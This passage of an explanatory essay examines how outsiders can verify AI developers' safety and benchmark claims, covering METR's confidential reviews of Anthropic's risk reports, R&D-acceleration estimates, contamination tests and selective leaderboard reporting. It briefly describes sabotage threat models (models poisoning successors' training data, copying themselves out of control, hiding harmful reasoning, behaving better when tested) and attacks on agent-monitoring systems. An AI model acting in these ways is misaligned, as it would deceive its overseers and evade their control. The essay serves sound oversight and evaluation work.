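Companies could run the comparisons on small models instead, but the results may not hold for larger ones. In DeepSeek's early experiments, trial-and-error training failed on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and succeeded only on larger ones. Alibaba's mathematics model was an exception. If DeepSeek had relied on those small tests, it would have abandoned the method R1 is known for.

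Review is also slow. Eight months passed between R1's preprint and its publication in Nature, and people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by then. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card only eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra, so a card that went through Nature's process might describe a model the company had already replaced twice. The delay is a serious problem for safety claims, which readers need when a model comes out, but it matters less for methods, since researchers were still building on R1's training method long after better models existed. A company could also submit the tests it reuses from card to card, which referees could examine without delaying any release.

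R1's referees couldn't retrain the model, and much of the assurance about its method came from laboratories that tried it afterwards. They could do so because DeepSeek had described the method in detail and released the weights. If OpenAI sent Nature a report on GPT-6.2, the referees could still demand contamination figures, ask which scores came from other reports, and object to a summary that was more favourable than the results. But nobody outside OpenAI could test the weights or repeat the training.

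Releasing the weights of a leading model would solve part of that problem but create a safety risk. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that users can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safety protections, and a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. That is a strong reason to keep the weights closed if a model can find serious flaws in software or help with biological weapons. The company can still submit its report for peer review, since referees can read it without having the weights.

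## The view that evaluators with confidential access can check what the public cannot

A journal's referees work mainly from the manuscript, so they may never learn what a company deliberately left out. Another proposal is to let a few trusted outsiders examine a company's confidential evidence and tell the public whether it supports what the company published. Financial auditors already work this way. They examine a publicly traded company's unpublished records, such as invoices, and state whether its published accounts are fair.

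Giving evaluators confidential access would let a company keep its training methods from rivals without asking readers to take its word for everything. Readers would have to rely on the evaluator instead, so they need to know how much the evaluator saw and how freely it could write about it.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues described the main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The table describes them in plainer words.

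| Access to | What an evaluator can do | What the evaluator still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | Ask questions and read the answers | How the model produced them |
| A service that returns some internal information, such as word probabilities | Measure how strongly the model prefers one answer to another | Most of the model's internal workings |
| The weights | Examine the internal workings and train the model further | The training data and the company's own test results |
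| Documents and staff | Read training records and internal results, and interview employees | Anything the company didn't record or chose not to share |

An evaluator who has only the public service can find a fault by asking the right question, but learns little from failing to find one. An evaluator with access to the weights can train the model a little further to see whether the safeguards were hiding a dangerous skill. A company can allow such tests on its own computers, so nobody has to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to state what access they had, because finding no faults is much weaker evidence when the evaluator could only question the model.

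In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits by how much assurance they give. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. No published review of a leading company comes close to the highest level. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

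### METR's terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of METR's funding. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. But it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it calls free tokens because companies charge by the token.

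For METR's most recent work at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers may therefore get METR's conclusions with only part of the evidence, but METR can warn them when this happens.

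Anthropic had more control under an earlier agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It made no redactions, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. But a right of veto weakens even the reviews that a company allows, because readers can't tell whether it blocked less favourable ones.

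METR also has to keep what it learns secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Still, each evaluator with access is another place a secret could leak from. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

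In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised a month earlier. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish all the relevant evidence, for reasons of competition and safety. It also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

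METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the four companies use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025 as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training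 data or copying itself out of the company's control.

METR received the full text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which asked the company to confirm the assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR followed up on some of the answers, asking, for example, for details about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR has published the checklist questions but hasn't been able to publish Anthropic's answers.

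Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions, which METR found small, clearly marked and justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR agreed that publishing these would plausibly have helped competitors. The only redacted material that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much the newer models differed from earlier ones. At METR's suggestion, the public report says that METR had seen this information.

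METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might act on a simple harmful motive without writing it down, so people reading its reasoning wouldn't notice. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

The review also improved the report, much as R1's referees improved DeepSeek's paper. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, and Anthropic had revised its text to address many of the others.

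Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed it in March after reading five passages that the public version left out. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried that Anthropic's alignment tests might be unreliable because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected that more remained undiscovered.

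METR added that its confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could have observed without confidential access.

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers of the public report saw only a summary of the survey, so they would have had little chance of noticing.

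METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

METR published a second version of the May review, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR had made such a judgment in October 2025.

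METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. In March and May, however, it openly relied on evidence from outside the reports, and it explained where Anthropic's own arguments fell short. Those criticisms are more informative than the verdicts, which alone might suggest that METR is easy to satisfy.

One of METR's criticisms in May was that Anthropic had worried about AI fully automating its research but had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up that research before then. By the summer, that possibility was the main question.

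### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic was clearly willing to include some embarrassing news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

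The public version gave less detail about the speed of research. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic put into use, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic was less certain in private. Its public account said that AI was speeding up the research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private account, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculation with the private figures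 and found a speed-up of 1.97 times on one leading indicator.

The public sentence's "less than 2" was true of the central estimate, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.3, and readers could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research by AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more compute, for example.

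METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold by that date.

Through confidential access, METR learned how close the underlying estimate was to the threshold. A referee with only the public report could have asked for the estimate, but would not have known it was so close. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it did not redact this comparison.

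Anthropic's own position soon changed. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed

The November review was part of a larger investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens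 from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR says the access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, in a description quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result is a little more believable because it went against METR's forecasts.

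The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. METR compared how fast that number had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before then).

METR calculated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It also tried other calculations before giving an overall judgement that took its other evidence into account.

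| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The second row is a reason to treat the first with caution. A confidence interval shows only how uncertain the answer is under one method of analysis. Other methods gave answers as low as 1.1, which would mean that hardly anything had changed.

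METR offers two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Or the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the progress since then look faster than it was.

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. A model could improve twice as fast on these tasks without improving as fast at choosing which research questions to pursue.

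METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase and other causes for about 0.2. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

In the public report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since the evidence included detailed data on how Anthropic trains its models. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the hidden content. Mowshowitz regrets that the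 missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could show whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR may have such a case, but it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence therefore may not all support an estimate of 2.

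It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high estimate was awkward for a company that had told the public "not yet" in August. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors like to hear that a company's products are improving quickly. The finding is therefore less convincing than an admission that could only have hurt the company.

### Gyges's objections

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group". In September, Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not independent or large enough for the job and had no real authority over Anthropic. Gyges was responding to Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

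The first complaint concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The financial ties are less direct. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded. More recently, METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected its money to end up at METR, but admits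 having no proof.

Gyges could have added that Karnofsky and three others wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed in October 2025. None of this shows that METR changed a finding to please anyone. But auditors have rules about such connections because outsiders can't tell whether a friendship has softened a judgement.

METR can fairly reply that it has other sources of money. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it names many other donors, though it doesn't list how much each gave. It could more easily do without the free tokens, which Gyges points out are worth a lot of money and are the main thing the companies sell. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and METR could meet that standard more convincingly by paying for its tokens out of donations.

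Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November investigation took about 28 person-weeks, which isn't much for a company of that size. But a small team can find faults even if it can't show that there are none. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. Readers don't have to trust METR's judgement as much in these cases, because the companies could confirm each vulnerability by trying the attack themselves.

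The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges expects METR's staff to know this and adjust their behaviour. Seven weeks after the essay appeared, METR published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold months earlier. A timid evaluator would have avoided publishing this, but readers can't know what METR might have written if its access had been secure. METR also can't order Anthropic to do anything. Only a law could change that, and the mandatory testing now under discussion in California would be a first step.

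### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more basic criticism of this approach. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. The claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the numbers mean, but there are no agreed rules for assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system.

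Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying about what it had seen, but they could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on METR's judgement.

Companies would benefit too, since they learn how competitors handle safety mainly from public documents, and sharing such details privately is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists also have different incentives from a company's employees, who gain more from moving fast. And if evaluators publish only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lazy one, which makes it easy for a company to choose a lenient evaluator.

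Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face explained its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as METR could.

The November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard, as Cotra's own reading of it illustrates. Cotra didn't work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted parts. From the public version and the text of Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable given an estimate of about 2, but another reader could point to the figure of 1.4, or to the analyses that gave as little as 1.1, and conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic redacted the evidence most likely to settle the question.

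In METR's defence, it probably could not have published a report without heavy redactions. Anthropic would not have published its internal data on training, so the public would have had to rely on the company's own statements about how fast it was improving its models. An evaluator's opinion has some value as evidence when readers know what the evaluator had access to, what terms it worked under and how reliable it has been in the past.

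Anthropic could make that opinion easier to test without helping its rivals. It could show the same evidence to a second evaluator, who would make an estimate without seeing METR's. If both estimates were about 2, readers would have less reason to worry that the answer depended on METR's judgement or friendships. Anthropic could also set a date for lifting the redactions, since details of how it trained models in 2026 will be much less useful to competitors in a few years.

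Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should ask for the full report. Lawmakers, whom Anthropic didn't choose and couldn't dismiss, would then see the evidence, though they would need their own experts to make sense of it.

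## Whether outsiders can check a benchmark score

METR could study Anthropic's benchmark scores from inside the company. Most readers have only the published number, such as 80% on a programming test. To confirm it, someone else has to give the model the same test and get about the same result. Outsiders can do this even with a closed model, but only if the company explains how it ran the test. A matching result still means little if the model learned the answers in training.

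### What a score depends on

A score applies to one version of a model, which may not be the version people can use. In April 2025 Meta announced a score for Llama 4 Maverick that put it second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the version Meta had released to the public was added to the ranking, it came 32nd. Even if a company clearly labels the version it tested, outsiders can check the score only while the company keeps offering that version.

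The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If it gets five attempts and one success is enough, its chance of passing is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

Scoring a model on the best of several attempts is fair for programs that automatic tests can check, since a user could also keep whichever version works. It is misleading for medical questions, because a patient can't tell which of five answers is right.

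Readers can also misread a score if they don't know how it is calculated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. That is well below the share of games they solved, because the score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, and slow solutions lose marks.

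The choice of questions also changes the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but with the same setup it scored 13.3% on the games that ARC Prize has made public.

### One model, two setups

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup. These figures are ARC Prize's own, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

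ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous model, which had a similar gap. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same plain interface and must choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

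| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made a large difference in the standard setup and almost none in the adapted one. The adapted setup was also cheaper at every effort level, costing $17,332 at maximum effort against $26,098 for the standard setup. The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best result from each setup, and those results came at different effort levels. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points instead of 37.

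OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its models did badly. It found that the official setup threw away the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work this way. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

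Someone who plans to use OpenAI's tools will learn more from the adapted score. The standard score is better for comparing OpenAI's model with Google's, though a common setup can still suit one company's models better. OpenAI's explanation is convincing, but OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was low, and companies have much less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score.

Readers go wrong when they compare scores from different setups. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% score without mentioning the setup. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% suggests a 92-point improvement. With the standard setup for both models, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the standard-setup score belongs beside the 99.9%, but its title overstates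 the harness's role. The adapted setup preserved and condensed the model's own reasoning but did not solve any puzzles for it.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and its testing code is open source, so outsiders can rerun the public games. For the winning entries in ARC Prize's annual competition, outsiders can also inspect and run the systems themselves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that all the winning systems are open source and run offline, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

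### The Evaluation Cards audit

Few published scores come with as much detail as ARC Prize's. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results from 30 organizations in a database that, in June 2026, held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The paper grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of measuring success.

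For 96.5% of the combinations, the database lacked at least one setting that the study required for rerunning the test. The study required only two settings for an ordinary test: the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, it also required the name of the software around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

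Both the developer and an outside tester had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, and the outside testers' records contained only 16.6%.

Readers can seldom compare one report with another. 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organizations had scored the same model in the same way, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. For example, three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

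The audit has several weaknesses, and most of them make reporting look worse than it is. It counts a setting as missing if it isn't in the database, even if the company printed it in a footnote to a system card. Some of the outsiders' results came from testing software that can save its settings automatically, which may explain part of their advantage over developers. OpenAI has not let users choose a temperature for many of its reasoning models, so a missing temperature for those models may not be a reporting failure.

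The database is also missing some independent results, which inflates the 98.2% figure. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, published its own GPT-5 results in August 2025, but Reuel and colleagues give FrontierMath as an example where only the developer had reported a score for GPT-5.

Some of the disagreements may come from treating different benchmarks or models as the same one. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right 77.4% of the time. In one of the audit's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% in one organization's test and 61.8% in another's, but the two may well have tested different models, because Llama 3.2 is a family whose largest member has about 90 times as many parameters as its smallest.

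The 94 groups are also a small part of the database. By another count in the same audit, only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters showed a disagreement. Most of these pairs probably had no two scores that could be compared directly. The 5% threshold does not account for chance. On a 30-question exam, two extra right answers are enough to exceed it.

The list of settings leaves out the exact prompts and the scoring code, so a second team couldn't repeat a test even with a record of every setting on the list.

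I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

The basic complaint still holds, though, because researchers who read developers' own documents found similar gaps. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, tried to fill in a standard form for three models. They could find the measure of success for only 5 of 11 capability scores for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with all nine for a fully open OLMo 2 model.

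### Testing for contamination without the training data

Rerunning a test can't reveal contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will get the same inflated score. With a closed model, outsiders can't search the training data for the test questions either.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes an indirect check based on the order of a benchmark's questions. In many benchmark files this order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. It may do so if it trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

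The tester joins all the questions into one long text and asks how probable the model considers it. The tester then shuffles the questions and asks again, many times. If m is the number of shuffles and k is the number that the model finds at least as probable as the published order, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01, meaning an uncontaminated model would produce such a result only one time in a hundred. A more sensitive version divides the file into sections, compares the published order with shuffled orders in each, and combines the results.

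Oren and colleagues tested this method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets. The more sensitive version detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training text, but none of the three that appeared once. They then applied the method to several public models and found little sign of widespread contamination.

A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, though it doesn't show how much the score rose. A negative result is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may have seen the questions only once, in a different order, or paraphrased. The method can give a false positive if the published order has a pattern, such as easy questions first, because a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file.

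This test requires the probability of every word in a text that the tester supplies, but not the model's weights. Companies generally don't provide these probabilities for closed models, so outsiders can't run the test. A company could still give them to an evaluator it chooses.

Outsiders can also check a score using only the model's answers. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. They kept the new problems private and checked that people found them about as hard as the old ones. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading closed models showed little or no drop. The comparison works only if the new questions are as difficult as the old ones, which is much harder to establish for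 research problems than for school arithmetic.

### Unpublished questions

A tester can also avoid published questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and as far as the researchers knew, no answer was public when they ran the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search and 46 without it. The full run with web access cost $116.

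This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do such calculations, and OpenAI didn't run the test. One of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came third, with 34.

The protection against contamination was not perfect. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues couldn't rule out a leak. Many problems were also variations on a contributor's recent paper. The model could not have copied the new answer, but it may have memorized the method. Its score fell only slightly without web access, which suggests that it had memorized a lot of the literature. A physicist would consider that knowledge, and it is a problem only if a reader takes the score as a sign of originality.

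Questions like these can be used only once with full confidence. The problems are now on a public website, and one of the answers has since appeared in the literature, so a company's report of 50 out of 50 next year will be much weaker evidence.

Keeping a benchmark's questions from the public is not enough if the company being tested has them. In January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its questions and answers. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Readers could not check whether OpenAI had kept that agreement, although Epoch was preparing a separate set of questions that OpenAI would not see.

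New questions may also have wrong reference answers. The physicists at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as mistakes, then found errors in their own solutions. They had good reason to recheck their solutions where the model disagreed with them, but nobody would have noticed if the model and an expert had made the same mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when experts regraded answers to other physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations, and models scoring close to the maximum.

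Testers can catch some faulty questions by trying them on people first. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each task in the earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Such testing is practical for visual puzzles but not for problems that only a handful of physicists understand.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, for a score of 80%. A different 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

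√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true ability is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. When two models take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The gap has to be about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose a company trains ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the company gains about 2.8 points without improving the model.

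| Number of questions | Standard error at 80% | Gap needed between two models | Average gain from the best of ten equal variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 11 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 5 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

These figures assume that the scores vary independently. But models tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores on the same test rise and fall together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, a gap of 3.5 points is enough on a 500-question test, and the best of ten gains only 1.9 points. Readers can't work out the correlation from two percentages. They need to know which questions each model got right, which companies could easily publish.

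The physics test shows why this helps. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, including all 46 that Claude Opus 5.5 solved. If the models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model one time in four. The test shows that both models are very good, but not which is better. Chandra and colleagues also ran each test only once per model, and they warn that this adds uncertainty.

The 14-point spread in GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 is far too wide for this kind of statistical error alone to explain, so the organizations must have tested or scored the model differently.

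### Selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, showed that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

The researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. A company that could withdraw the lower-scoring copy would have gained from luck alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart.

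Private testing also gives a company data about what voters like. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This resembles contamination but is milder, since the model learns the style of the test instead of the answers.

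Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the Arena. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and replied that a released model keeps collecting new votes, so any advantage from a lucky start fades. New votes do correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a model tuned to please voters. A score in a system card gets no new votes, so if the company picked a lucky variant, the extra 2.8 points stay in the card until someone tests the model on new questions.

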